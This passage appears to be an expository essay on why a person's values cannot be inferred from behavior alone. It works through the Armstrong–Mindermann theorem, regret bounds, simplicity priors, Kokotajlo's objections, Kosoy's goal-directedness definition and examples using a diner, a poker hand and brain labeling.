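$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R) + \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,-R) = \big(\max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - V_R^{\pi}\big) + \big(V_R^{\pi} - \min_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'}\big) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - \min_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'}.$$

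When the two regrets are added, the value of π cancels, leaving the spread of R, which is the difference between the best and worst values any policy can achieve under R. At least one of the regrets must therefore be at least half the spread. The bound follows from taking the R with the largest spread, because that spread is also the most that any policy can lose. Everitt and colleagues worked with rewards between 0 and 1, so their mirror image of R is 1 − R, but the argument is the same.

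For a single lunch, let cake be worth +1 and salad −1, or the reverse. The spread is 2.

| What the helper serves | Regret if the diner values cake | Regret if the diner values salad | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| cake | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| salad | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| whichever a coin toss decides (on average) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The coin toss attains the bound exactly, and no other strategy does better. Most value learners instead settle on one reward function and maximize it. If the negative of that function is the right one, the best policy for the chosen reward is the worst possible policy for the person, and the regret is the whole spread. This can produce the near-maximal regret that Armstrong and Mindermann describe as possible for a learner that acts on an inferred reward.

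A later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), similarly proves that if the set of candidate rewards is uninformative enough, every policy risks losing at least half of the attainable value. In its example, an agent can move between two states, and each of two candidate rewards favors a different state. The agent can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value whichever reward is correct.

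These worst-case bounds depend on the least favorable reward function in the set, regardless of how likely it is. Someone who is 99 percent sure that the diner prefers cake can serve cake at an expected loss of 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 points. The worst-case loss is still 2 points, but few people would worry about it. Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising, since allowing every possible corruption leaves effectively no connection between the observed reward and the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann say much the same of theirs. The practical question is whether the learner has any grounds for being 99 percent sure.

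### Where the probabilities come from

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each reward function and updates it according to how well that function predicts the behavior. For this it needs the likelihood of the policy given the reward function,

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p).$$

The term $P(\pi \mid R, p)$ is 1 if p turns R into π and 0 if it doesn't, so the likelihood of π given R is the total prior probability of all the planners that turn R into π. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, this likelihood is undefined without a prior P(p).

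In the cake example, an observer might assign a prior probability of 0.7 to the maximizer and 0.1 to each of the other three planners. A diner who values cake more would then take cake with probability 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, and one who values salad more would take it with probability 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Seeing the diner take cake therefore favors a preference for cake by 4 to 1. If the observer swaps the probabilities of the maximizer and the minimizer, the same observation favors a preference for salad by 4 to 1. If the observer gives all four planners equal probability, it favors neither. The direction of the evidence depends on whether the observer thought maximizers more likely than minimizers before seeing the choice.

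Observing more lunches won't correct a bad prior. If the diner takes cake again the next day, the odds stay at 4 to 1, because every combination that fits the first lunch also predicts the second with certainty. The planner and the reward function are fixed, so there is no noise to average out. The observer can't get the 0.7 by watching other diners either, because the same planners would fit each of them.

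The prior has to come from something other than behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a prior that favors simple explanations doesn't single out the right pair of values and rationality either.

### An agent with three buttons

The problem also arises with plausible accounts of an agent, not only with strange ones such as a person who hates cake and eats it anyway. In an essay on it, Armstrong constructed an agent for which several incompatible accounts all sound reasonable.

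The agent can press either of two buttons, B(0) and B(1). An outside observer controls a third button, X. The agent is programmed only to press B(0) repeatedly, switch to B(1) if the observer presses X, switch back if the observer presses X again, and shut off after a fixed number of turns.

Armstrong considers three reward functions the agent might have. The first counts presses of B(0), so pressing X overrides what the agent wants, like coercive brain surgery. The second counts presses of B(1), so pressing X frees the agent, as if from tiresome social obligations. The third counts presses of B(0) until X is pressed, then presses of B(1), and switches again each time X is pressed. Under this third function, X only changes which button gives the agent pleasure, and the agent is rational throughout.

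Suppose there are ten turns and the observer presses X once, after the fourth. The agent presses B(0) four times and B(1) six times.

| What the agent values | Score | What a helper in control of X should do |
|---|---|---|
| pressing B(0) | 4 | never press X |
| pressing B(1) | 6 | press X once, before the first turn |
| pressing whichever button X currently selects | 10 | anything |

The helper knows everything this agent does but still doesn't know whether to press X. The words "surgery" and "obligations" make the stories persuasive, but the person telling the story supplied those words.

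People have buttons like X too. Armstrong and Mindermann mention machine-learning systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from their purchases that they really like the products. A learner that treats every purchase as rational can't distinguish manipulating its users from serving them.

One reader objected that Armstrong had made the problem insoluble by leaving out the biology. The reader argued that if pressing X reduced the agent's evolutionary fitness, there would be reason to think that X had damaged the agent and that it really valued pressing B(0). But this solution adds the assumption that damage to fitness is a sign of thwarted values. That assumption fits people poorly, since they use contraception and don't usually regard it as an injury. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests that "reproductive success" may be the most likely principled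 answer to what the human brain is optimizing, but adds that this isn't the answer we are looking for.

### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 does not prevent a learner from predicting behavior. All compatible pairs make the same predictions, so a learner that only has to predict lunch orders or copy a skilled person can use any of them. Christiano separates prediction from inferring values by imagining unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The table would solve prediction, but he thinks finding any reasonable approximation to what the person wants would still be an open problem. For Christiano, the model of error "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair," because a learner must know which parts of the person's behavior are mistakes to do better than the person.

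The theorem also depends on allowing every planner. If the learner may consider only maximizers, the diner's choice of cake shows a preference for cake. If the learner excludes only the minimizer and gives the remaining three planners equal probability, the choice favors a preference for cake by 2 to 1.

Readers of Armstrong's essay argued about how much of a restriction is enough. One said that they had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich when they could have stabbed themselves, and that this was enough to discard the negated reward functions. But a person who wants to be stabbed and always does the opposite of what they want would also have made the sandwich. We reject that explanation because we are confident that the reader did not want to be stabbed, which is a well-founded assumption about their values.

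More broadly, the reader argued that there are plenty of good assumptions of this kind, so needing them isn't a strong argument against IRL. Armstrong replied that he wanted to make IRL work, but that nobody had spelled out the assumptions in nearly enough detail. Excluding a few absurd reward functions is easy, but he thought that excluding enough of them to leave only reasonable ones might amount to writing out the person's values by hand. The reader expected a modest number of tests to remove most of the harmful candidates. Theorem 1 doesn't settle this disagreement, because it shows that at least one assumption is needed but not how many.

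Shah and colleagues propose two assumptions that would be enough to escape the obvious counterexamples. One is that people choose close to optimally, which excludes minimizers. This is plausible for choosing lunch, but less so for decisions whose effects nobody understands. In the discussion of Armstrong's essay, a participant asked what would follow if human actions were making a dystopian future more likely than random actions would. A learner that assumed people do better than chance would have to infer that people prefer the dystopia.

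Alternatively, the learner could watch people on tasks where their reward is already known, work out how they plan, and apply the result to other tasks. For example, suppose we assume that the diner prefers ten dollars to five. If they take the ten whichever plate it is on, they are neither minimizing their reward nor acting out of habit. Provided they choose food the same way they choose money, taking the cake then shows that they prefer it. But people may well have different biases on different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

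Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, use known rewards without modeling the planner. They train a neural network to predict rewards directly from behavior, using examples labeled with the reward each demonstrator was pursuing. The demonstrators don't have to pursue their rewards well. If they all did the opposite of what they wanted, the network would learn to infer that someone who chose cake preferred salad. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the method infers rewards as accurately as the behavior allows, as long as the people it later observes behave like those in the training data. In simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred rewards from even arbitrarily bad demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations permitted.

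The labels provide information that behavior alone could not. In a simulation, the researchers know the right labels because they chose the rewards. To train such a network on the diner's lunches, someone would first have to decide which lunches were mistakes.

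## Does preferring the simplest explanation solve the problem?

Scientists also work with data that fit many explanations, and they usually prefer the simplest one, a rule called Occam's razor. Suppose the diner has taken cake at twenty lunches in a row. "Cake every day" fits the record, but so does "cake for twenty days, then salad". For every pattern that continues with cake, there is one that continues with salad, so an observer who gives all patterns equal weight has no reason to expect cake over salad. The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning generalize this result. They show that no prediction method beats any other when averaged over all possible data. An observer who gives more weight to simple patterns expects cake.

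Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers usually get around no-free-lunch theorems by preferring the simplest explanation, but they argue that this doesn't work for their theorem. They proved that some very simple explanations of a person's behavior get the person's values completely wrong. They also conjecture that the right explanation is probably not among the simplest, and most of the later dispute is about this conjecture.

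### Measuring simplicity

Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a complete description of an object. A string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record itself can print it.

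A learner can give an object of complexity K a prior weight of $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. If "then salad" adds ten bits to the program for the diner's lunches, the learner initially favors "cake every day" by $2^{10}$ to 1, or about 1,000 to 1.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the complexities they assign differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one into the other, but there is no limit on how large that number can be. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which the digit 0 stands for the right account of a person's values and planning, while every other account takes an enormous program. Applying Occam's razor would then immediately give the person's values, but only because the designer had already put them into the language.

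### Simple explanations with the wrong values

The degenerate pairs from the last section explain the diner's choice of cake as habit, a desire for cake for its own sake, or perversity. They are simple because a few lines of code are enough to build them from the policy.

Take any planner-reward pair that fits the diner's behavior, however subtle. A program for that pair already contains everything needed to generate the policy π, since running the planner on the reward function produces it. To get the habit explanation, add a few lines that set every reward to zero and define a planner that returns π regardless of the reward. So for every compatible pair (p, R),

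$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c,$$

where c is the length of the extra lines. The same reasoning covers the other two degenerate pairs. Since the inequality holds for every compatible pair, it holds for the simplest one, so no pair can beat the degenerate ones by more than c bits. This is Proposition 7.

Proposition 8 concerns the negated pair, in which the person wants the opposite of R and pursues it by the opposite of p:

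$$|K(-p, -R) - K(p, R)| \le c.$$

A short instruction to flip both signs turns either pair into the other, so neither can be much more complex than the other. For the impatient diner of the last section, the instruction only has to reverse the sign of each reward and replace "take the larger" with "take the smaller". Even the minus signs needn't add any complexity, because a programmer could record displeasure instead of pleasure.

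Both proofs take only a few lines and rely mostly on a definition. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if none of these conversions adds more than c bits. They show that the propositions hold in any such language, and argue separately that ordinary languages are c-reasonable for a small c. Picking the action with the highest reward, for example, needs little more than a loop and a comparison. The rigged language is not c-reasonable for a small c, because the negation of a one-digit pair is enormously long in that language. Armstrong and Mindermann leave it to intuition how small c must be for a language to count as reasonable.

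A pair within c bits of the simplest pair can still have a much lower prior probability, since a difference of twenty bits is a factor of about a million. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, complained that the constant c could be large and asked for an upper bound on it.

### Charging for running time

Perhaps program length is the wrong measure. The explanation "cake for its own sake" is short but wastes computation. To choose among ten dishes, its planner runs the diner's whole policy ten times, once per dish, because it computes each dish's reward by checking whether the diner would take it.

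Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that penalize slow programs. One adds the running time to the length of the program, and the other adds the logarithm of the running time. On the logarithmic measure, making a program ten times slower adds only about 3.3 bits. The habit explanation isn't slow anyway, because its planner doesn't use the reward and runs the policy only once.

To make the other two degenerate pairs fast, they let the planner read the reward function's code. When the planner recognizes code of the form "one point for whatever this policy does", it skips the comparison and runs the policy directly. The pair is then almost as fast as the policy. They state this result as Proposition 10 but only sketch its proof.

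Armstrong and Mindermann also reject several quicker fixes. Limiting the complexity of the reward function doesn't exclude the habit explanation, whose reward is zero everywhere, and limiting the complexity of the planner doesn't exclude the other two, whose planners are trivial. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three. But a hybrid could explain the diner's weekday lunches by habit and the weekend ones by a desire for cake for its own sake, dividing the complexity in whatever proportion the rule requires. They remark that most such proposals they have heard are motivated by a wish to escape the theorem, not by a principled account of planners and rewards.

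### Is the right explanation more complex?

Conjecture 9 in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper holds that any "reasonable" pair, meaning one that fits human judgments about when people are being rational, is considerably more complex than the simplest compatible pair. If the conjecture is true, a learner can't single out the right pair from others of similar complexity by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann don't try to prove it, since a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably already solve the problem of inferring values.

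Their main argument is that a reasonable pair has to specify more than a degenerate one. In experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A reasonable account of those buyers has to specify how strong anchoring is for each person and product, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. More generally, a reasonable pair determines the person's regret in every situation they could face. The degenerate pairs don't contain this information, because under them regret is the same everywhere.

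Armstrong later illustrated this in *Toy model of preference bias and extra information* with a chocolate auction where bidders do best by bidding what the chocolate is worth to them. Before each sale, the announcer mentions either 60 or 0 and calls milk chocolate "sweet" and dark chocolate "sour". One bidder behaves as follows.

| Number mentioned | Bid for "sweet" milk chocolate | Bid for "sour" dark chocolate |
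|---|---|---|
| 60 | €50 | €40 |
| 0 | €30 | €20 |

The bids move €10 toward the number the bidder has just heard. This could be anchoring, or the bidder could enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. The bids are also €10 higher for milk chocolate than for dark. The bidder may value milk at €40 and dark at €30. Or they may value milk at €30 and dark at €40, but mistakenly bid €10 more for milk because "sweet" is a pleasant word and €10 less for dark because "sour" is an unpleasant one. Or the words may really change how much they enjoy the chocolate. Combining the two explanations for the number's effect with the three for the difference between milk and dark gives six pairs that all produce the same bids, and picking one takes about 2.6 bits.

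Letting the bidder choose which number the announcer mentions wouldn't rule out the account without bias. Someone who enjoys echoing numbers should ask for 0 and enjoy naming a low price, while someone who knew about their anchoring bias would ask for the true value of the chocolate, to cancel the bias. But if the bidder does ask for the true value, we could keep the account without bias by adding a further pleasure in asking for accurate numbers. Armstrong says this addition looks contrived to us because we assume that people want money and are fairly good at getting it. He thinks these assumptions are true, but a machine doesn't learn them from watching bids.

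In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong argues that biases and preferences together contain more information than behavior does, so something besides behavior has to supply the rest. One reader doubted this because behavior includes a lot of detail that is unrelated to anyone's preferences and that an account in terms of preferences leaves out. Armstrong answered that "people always do exactly what they want" explains all of the behavior and is strictly simpler than any account that includes biases. Proposition 7 doesn't establish that this explanation is strictly simpler, only that it is nearly as simple as the simplest one, whichever that is.

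The NeurIPS reviewer had questioned the same weak point. The draft stated the claim formally and assumed that a person's biases remain complex even for someone who already knows the policy. The reviewer called this "a strong assumption that is not justified in the paper" but found the authors' reply convincing and raised the score. The paper now states the claim as a conjecture and gives qualitative arguments for it.

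### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thinks these arguments give very little support to the conjecture. He points out that everything Armstrong and Mindermann proved is compatible with the opposite hypothesis, that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the person's behavior. The habit explanation contains the policy, and the shortest way to write down the policy might be to run the person's real planner on their real reward function. In that case, a program for the habit explanation would contain the person's real values plus a few lines to disguise them, so it would be slightly longer than a program for the intended pair.

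The example below shows the disagreement with invented numbers, assuming that building a degenerate pair takes 20 bits and a negation takes 1 bit.

| | Kokotajlo's hypothesis | Conjecture 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest program for the policy | 1,000 bits | 900 bits |
| Intended pair | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Degenerate pairs | 1,020 bits | 920 bits |
| Intended pair, negated | 1,001 bits | 1,001 bits |
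| Odds of intended pair against a degenerate one | about a million to 1 in favor | about $10^{24}$ to 1 against |

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that human biases are intricate shows that the intended pair is long. But the conjecture also requires that a shorter pair generate the same behavior, which their argument doesn't show. As Kokotajlo observes, a messy brain in a varied environment will produce a complicated policy, so even the shortest program for that policy will be long.

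He also argues that one description can contain more information than another without being more complex. Every way of generating a policy contains information that the policy lacks, because other ways would have generated the same policy. The phrase "twenty nines" is shorter than the twenty-digit number it describes, yet it also shows how to spell "twenty", which the number doesn't. Similarly, the intended pair can reveal a person's biases and still be the shortest description of what they do.

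Armstrong and Mindermann's last argument is that people have spent thousands of years looking for a simple way to infer values from behavior and have failed. Kokotajlo answers that nobody has done the search Occam's razor calls for, which would check every possible pair, starting with the simplest, against all of a person's behavior.

### What Armstrong answered

Armstrong answered by comparing the pairs to two compressed image files. One unpacks into a single picture, which stands for the person's policy. The other unpacks into the same picture and a second, intricate one, which stands for the person's biases in every situation. The second file has to be larger unless there is a simple way to work out the second picture from the first. Armstrong granted that such a way might exist, but took the failure to find one as evidence that it doesn't. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes what is in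 dispute, because if the intended pair is the shortest program for the policy, both files are about the same size.

Kokotajlo seems to have the better of this exchange. In a footnote to his own reply, Armstrong calculated that if n programs of the intended pair's length or shorter generate the policy, identifying the right one takes only $\log_2 n$ bits beyond the policy. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, n is small, and one can get from behavior to biases by searching the 1,000-bit programs until one produces this policy, then looking at its parts. This method is simple to describe, but there are $2^{1000}$ programs to search. Philosophers and economists would have failed to find a simple method whether or not the hypothesis was true, so their failure is weak evidence against it.

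Armstrong also said he wasn't very worried about the three degenerate pairs themselves, since two bits of information would exclude them. He worried about the almost equally degenerate pairs that would remain, such as the hybrid of weekday habit and weekend desire. Each new exclusion would let in others, so he feared that a programmer would end up writing out the right pair by hand. This is a serious problem if Conjecture 9 is true. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, these remaining pairs are also more complex than the right one, and the learner never reaches them.

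Armstrong thinks the right pair also seems simpler to people than it is. We read one another's wishes and mistakes without effort, and we find it hard to ignore that ability when judging how complicated an explanation is. Recognizing faces also seemed simple until engineers tried to program it.

Another participant in the discussion doubted the hypothesis because people probably don't contain a reward function that drives their behavior. If they don't, the shortest program for a person's behavior will describe something else, such as neurons and how they learn, and it will contain a planner and reward function only if someone adds them. The participant also thought that many planner-reward pairs would be about as complex as the right one, so the right one would be the simplest only by great luck.

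Kokotajlo objected that similar complexity isn't equal complexity. A theory with a small, pointless change is nearly as simple as the original, yet scientists who prefer simplicity don't end up choosing it. This answers the argument from similar complexity but not the argument about brains, which Kokotajlo half accepts. He expects better theories of the mind to divide it into many components, with no obvious planner and reward among them. People will then have to argue about which parts a machine should be faithful to and which it should improve on. Kokotajlo doesn't believe his own hypothesis and claims only that Armstrong and Mindermann haven't refuted it.

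Kokotajlo has other reasons for doubt. The shortest program that produces a person's behavior might be very strange. It could simulate a simple universe for a very long time, until creatures evolved there who happened to write out the person's policy, and then copy what they wrote. A complexity measure that also penalizes running time would exclude this program, and Kokotajlo thinks such a measure might do better.

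He also considers a more ordinary case, in which someone says they care about the poor but gives little, gives where others will see it, and gives to charities that achieve nothing. On one account, they do care about the poor, and each failing has a separate excuse. The simpler account is that they want others, and themselves, to believe that they care. Anyone who accepts the second account because it is simpler is using something like Occam's razor. Kokotajlo says a single case could matter only as a counterexample to the razor, and this one doesn't look like one to him. But in the similar case of the smoker from the first section, "they want to smoke" is simpler than "they want to quit and are too impatient", and it may still be false.

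Armstrong and Mindermann give only a supporting role to what is probably the best argument for Conjecture 9. People from different cultures disagree about which choices are rational, and even one person's judgment changes from day to day. If two observers know all of a person's behavior and still endorse different accounts of that person's values, at most one of those accounts can be the simplest. Choosing the simplest account would therefore mean rejecting at least one observer's account, and nothing in the person's behavior shows that we should.

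### The comparison with physics

Kokotajlo's broadest objection is that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining initial conditions with laws. A degenerate theory could instead start with an empty void and have only one law, that this exact history happens. Another could treat the whole history as the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Anyone can build these theories from the true one with a few extra lines, and the true laws are complex and not yet fully known. By Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning, Occam's razor shouldn't be able to find the laws of physics, and few philosophers of science would accept that.

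Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict what happens, which corresponds to predicting what a person does. A physicist with unlimited data and computing power would have no work left. Someone who wanted to help the diner could use the same resources to predict every lunch the diner would ever order, but would still have to decide what to serve.

Kokotajlo countered that physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had been different, and for that they need the right division into laws and initial conditions. Suppose somebody asks whether publishing nuclear launch codes would have led to a war. The theory with an empty void and a single all-inclusive law implies that publishing them would have been safe, because initial conditions make no difference under that theory and history would have gone exactly as it did.

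The example is good, but a reader of the exchange suggested a way around it. A learner could give its predictor a video of the codes appearing on the internet and have it predict what comes next, without dividing anything into laws and conditions. A predictor that handled unfamiliar situations well would get this right. No similar method works for the diner, because Armstrong and Mindermann's problem already assumes the learner knows what the diner would do in every imaginable situation.

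Armstrong gave his own comparison in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. He imagined a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Both theories predict every experimental result equally well, so no experiment can change the relative odds a physicist gives them at the start.

Physicists can ignore whether the angels exist, because engineers who believed in them would build the same satellites. Uncertainty about values is just as permanent, but a machine that acts on the wrong account of people's values will do the wrong thing. One reader of the essay noticed that physics has an exception, since an agent who cared about the welfare of angels would have a reason to find out whether they exist, and would act differently depending on the answer. A machine built to serve people's values is in that position, because what it should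 do depends on the part of the theory that never affects the predictions.

When two theories fit past data but make different predictions, later observations can test whether the simpler one was the better choice, and preferring simplicity has a long record of success in such cases. That record doesn't extend to two pairs that predict the same behavior forever, because no observed behavior could favor one over the other. A learner that uses simplicity to choose between them therefore makes a normative assumption. Even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis were true, the learner could not confirm it by observing behavior.

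### The sign of the reward

The negation result doesn't depend on any of this. In the table of invented numbers, the intended pair is one bit simpler than its negation under either hypothesis. That makes the odds 2 to 1, so a helper who serves cake would lose the full 2 points a third of the time, or 0.67 points on average. A few more bits would reduce that loss considerably, but the size and direction of the gap depend on the language. A language with a built-in command for "take the largest" and none for "take the smallest" favors explanations in which people pursue what they want, and swapping the commands makes it favor explanations in which they avoid it.

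Kokotajlo answered that if the razor can't separate a pair from its negation, it should fail everywhere, because any theory has a twin in which two changes cancel out. In a sense it does. Physicists could call electrons positive and protons negative, reverse the signs in their equations to match, and predict the same experimental results. No one can say which convention is simpler, but the choice doesn't matter because no one is trying to maximize charge. A helper does try to maximize the diner's reward, so if it has the sign wrong, it will do the worst possible thing for the diner.

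So, given a reasonable language, simplicity provably can't be relied on to find the sign of a person's values. The missing assumption may be very small, since a single bit is enough to say that people lean toward what they want. Whether a learner needs much more than that bit depends on Conjecture 9, which remains open. If it does need more, the extra assumptions might be easier to state than Armstrong feared. He suggests that a machine that already understood human concepts might only need to be told to read a collection of psychology research and treat it as roughly true.

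### Goals that are simpler than the behavior

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has tried to define an agent's goal in a way that excludes degenerate readings. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong treats the division of an agent into preferences and rationality as a way of interpreting the agent, close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Kosoy's definition gives a test for when that interpretation is worth using. If a short description of a goal accounts for behavior that would otherwise require a long program, the agent probably has that goal.

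In chess, for example, the rules and the aim of winning fit on a page, but a program that plays well within a reasonable time is large and takes a lot of computation to develop. Measuring length alone would miss this difference, because a program that searched every possible game would play perfectly and also fit on a page. Kosoy therefore uses a measure C that counts running time and memory as well as length, including the time and memory needed to produce the program.

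Let U be a utility function, which scores whole histories, and let ζ be the agent's beliefs about its environment. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if some U and ζ satisfy

$$C(\pi') \ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + C(U) + g$$

for every policy π′ that scores at least as well as π by U and ζ. The first term on the right measures how far the beliefs depart from $\zeta_0$, a default that favors simple environments. In words, any policy that achieves the goal this well has to be more complex than the goal and the beliefs together, by a margin of g.

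Suppose the goal of winning at chess takes 100 units to describe, the beliefs add nothing, and the simplest policy that wins as often as a given player takes 5,000. The player then scores 5,000 − 100 = 4,900 for the goal of winning. The degenerate interpretations score much lower.

- If the player values making exactly the moves they make, describing the goal takes about as many units as describing the player's policy. The margin is around zero.
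- If the player values nothing, every policy does equally well, including one that always makes the first legal move. The margin is again around zero.
- If the player wants to lose and keeps failing, a very cheap policy of playing badly does better at that goal, so the margin can't be large.

Kosoy's definition therefore excludes even the negated goal, which simplicity alone can't do. It does so by giving agents credit only for goals they achieve. This means assuming that nobody can be like the minimizer, who consistently gets the opposite of what they want. That assumption about how people's values relate to their behavior seems sensible for chess players, but nobody could learn it by watching them.

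Kosoy hoped to prove that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals, meaning that any two goals that give an agent a high score recommend nearly the same behavior. She presented this conjecture as opposed to Armstrong's thesis that preferences can't be deduced from behavior alone. When a reader objected that different utility functions could still lead to the same policy, she answered that the aim is to produce behavior that serves the unknown goal. For example, a machine might watch someone who does as well as possible with limited computing power, then pursue the same goal with more computing power. She said her formal statement of the conjecture was probably false, though another version might work.

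Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) introduced a related measure of how agent-like a policy is, with a new conjecture about the uniqueness of the policy's utility function. In the discussion, a reader asked whether one could slightly change the utility function in situations that the best policy never reaches. Kosoy agreed that this made the conjecture as stated "obviously false" and suggested repairs. Another reader pointed out that a short brute-force search program can pursue a goal very effectively and still get a low score. Kosoy replied that, for this reason, she regards the version that ignores computing resources as a toy model.

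Laurent Orseau and colleagues made the assumption about planning explicit in a 2018 method for deciding whether a system is an agent or "just a device". According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), they gave simple utility functions more weight but fixed the planner in advance, assuming that an agent takes the best action except for occasional random ones. The method therefore uses simplicity only to choose among goals, and it doesn't consider the possibility that a person always does the opposite of what they want.

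The smoker who wants to quit shows a drawback of such assumptions. "Never smoke" is about as simple as a policy can be, and it achieves the goal of quitting perfectly. Under Kosoy's definition, a person can't score highly on a goal that such a simple policy serves better than their own behavior does, so the definition doesn't support the interpretation that the smoker values quitting. Extra computing power wouldn't help either, because a smoker who gives tomorrow's harm half its weight has already done the calculation correctly.

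## Can a person's inner workings or own words settle what they value?

In the no-free-lunch theorem, the learner knows everything a person would do but nothing about how their brain produces that behavior. Philosophers had already considered whether to restrict an interpreter in this way. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) recounts how Donald Davidson asked in 1973 how to work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behavior alone. Replying the next year, David Lewis allowed the interpreter every physical fact about the stranger. The theorem applies to Davidson's interpreter, but Lewis's could also examine the stranger's brain.

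### Alice's poker hand

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show what examining a person's inner workings could add. Alice and Bob are playing Texas Hold'em, in which each player makes the best five-card hand from two private cards and five shared ones. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Alice holds two more kings, which gives her a full house that Bob can beat only if he holds the other two tens. Going by the cards alone, Alice beats 989 of the 990 pairs Bob could hold, but he has been betting very confidently.

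Alice calls in a poker game, matching Bob's bet so that they compare hands. She may want the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a big pot. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet either could lead her to call.

| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob |
|---|---|---|
| What she bases her estimate on | her cards and the shared cards | how Bob is behaving |
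| When she calls | her chance of winning is above one half | her chance of winning is below one half |
| Her estimate in this hand | almost certain to win | likely to lose |
| What she does | calls | calls |

An observer can't tell which Alice is playing from the call alone, but could by reading her algorithm. Watching more hands would also tell these two apart. If Alice knew Bob's cards, the one who wants money would call when she was ahead, and the other would call when she was behind. But an Alice who wants Bob to win and always does the opposite of what she wants would play every hand just like the one who wants money.

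We can tell what Alice wants from her algorithm only if we know what its variables stand for. Suppose someone deletes the variable names from the first algorithm. It now computes a number x from Alice's cards and the shared cards, and calls if x is above one half. She wants money if x is her estimate of her own chance of winning, but she wants Bob to win if x is her estimate of his. If we assume she knows the rules, x seems to be her own chance, since it goes up when she has better cards. But if she were a beginner who had the ranking of hands backward, x could be her estimate of Bob's chance, because she would expect him to win when she held a full house.

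This is the problem of symbol grounding, or determining what the symbols inside a system refer to. Armstrong suggests treating it empirically, by finding internal variables that predict things in the outside world. He warns that an observer could pick variables so complicated that they match almost anything. The method also relies on people's beliefs being roughly accurate, as the example of the beginner shows.

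### From wiring to labels

Armstrong later distinguished three levels of access to an agent. With black-box access, an observer can put the agent in any situation and see what it does, which reveals its policy. With white-box access, the observer can also follow the algorithm step by step, but without names for its parts. Structured white-box access adds the names, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". Complete access at one level gives complete knowledge of that level, so the hard part is inferring the next level from the one before.

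Many algorithms produce the same policy, but Armstrong thinks a preference for simplicity is very effective at choosing among them. A perfect brain scan would make even that preference unnecessary, though it wouldn't determine how to label the algorithm's parts. For the diner who compares 0.4 for cake with 0.3 for salad and picks cake, a scan might find one circuit that produces these two numbers and another that selects the larger. We could label the circuits "pleasure" and "take the better", or equally "displeasure" and "take the worse", without changing anything in the brain.

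The scan doesn't rule out the habit explanation either. An observer can label nearly the whole brain the "action selector" and apply the label "preferences" to a wire that only passes signals along. Armstrong notes that this labeling is simpler than a sensible one, because it doesn't require specifying where one part ends and the next begins.

To choose a labeling, the observer needs what Armstrong calls structural assumptions, which include normative ones. Assuming that preferences change more slowly than beliefs would stop an observer from swapping those two labels, but it wouldn't settle the sign in the diner's case, since displeasure can be as stable as pleasure. Other assumptions are more specific, for instance that a red face and shouting denote anger. Armstrong hopes that a few of these would let a machine work out the rest of how people understand one another. Language models may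 already have learned much of this from human writing. In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that an observer couldn't separate them even with many examples.

One reader argued for the optimistic view with the example of a hockey game. The teams switch ends at the start of the second period, and every player begins shooting at the opposite goal. A description that separates the team's aim from its skills needs only one change, while any other description needs to change almost entirely. Armstrong replied that people find this division easy because they already understand minds, and that it is worth testing whether a machine would find it easy too. The example is a good reason to expect a machine to separate aims from skills, but it doesn't show which of a person's habits are aims, because few habits reverse so clearly.

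If preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, as Armstrong holds, they may not correspond to any one part of the brain. Observers might have to calculate them from many parts, and even with a perfect brain scan, they could not identify a person's preferences until someone chose how to calculate them.

### Looking for goals in machines

Researchers can inspect every number inside an artificial system and rerun it as often as they like, so goals should be easier to find there than in people. Some methods still use only behavior. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed one in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which scores how much better we can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a given goal. For a single decision among k actions, the score of policy π for utility function U is

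$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\right],$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the Boltzmann-rational policy for U. The second term is the accuracy of guessing at random.

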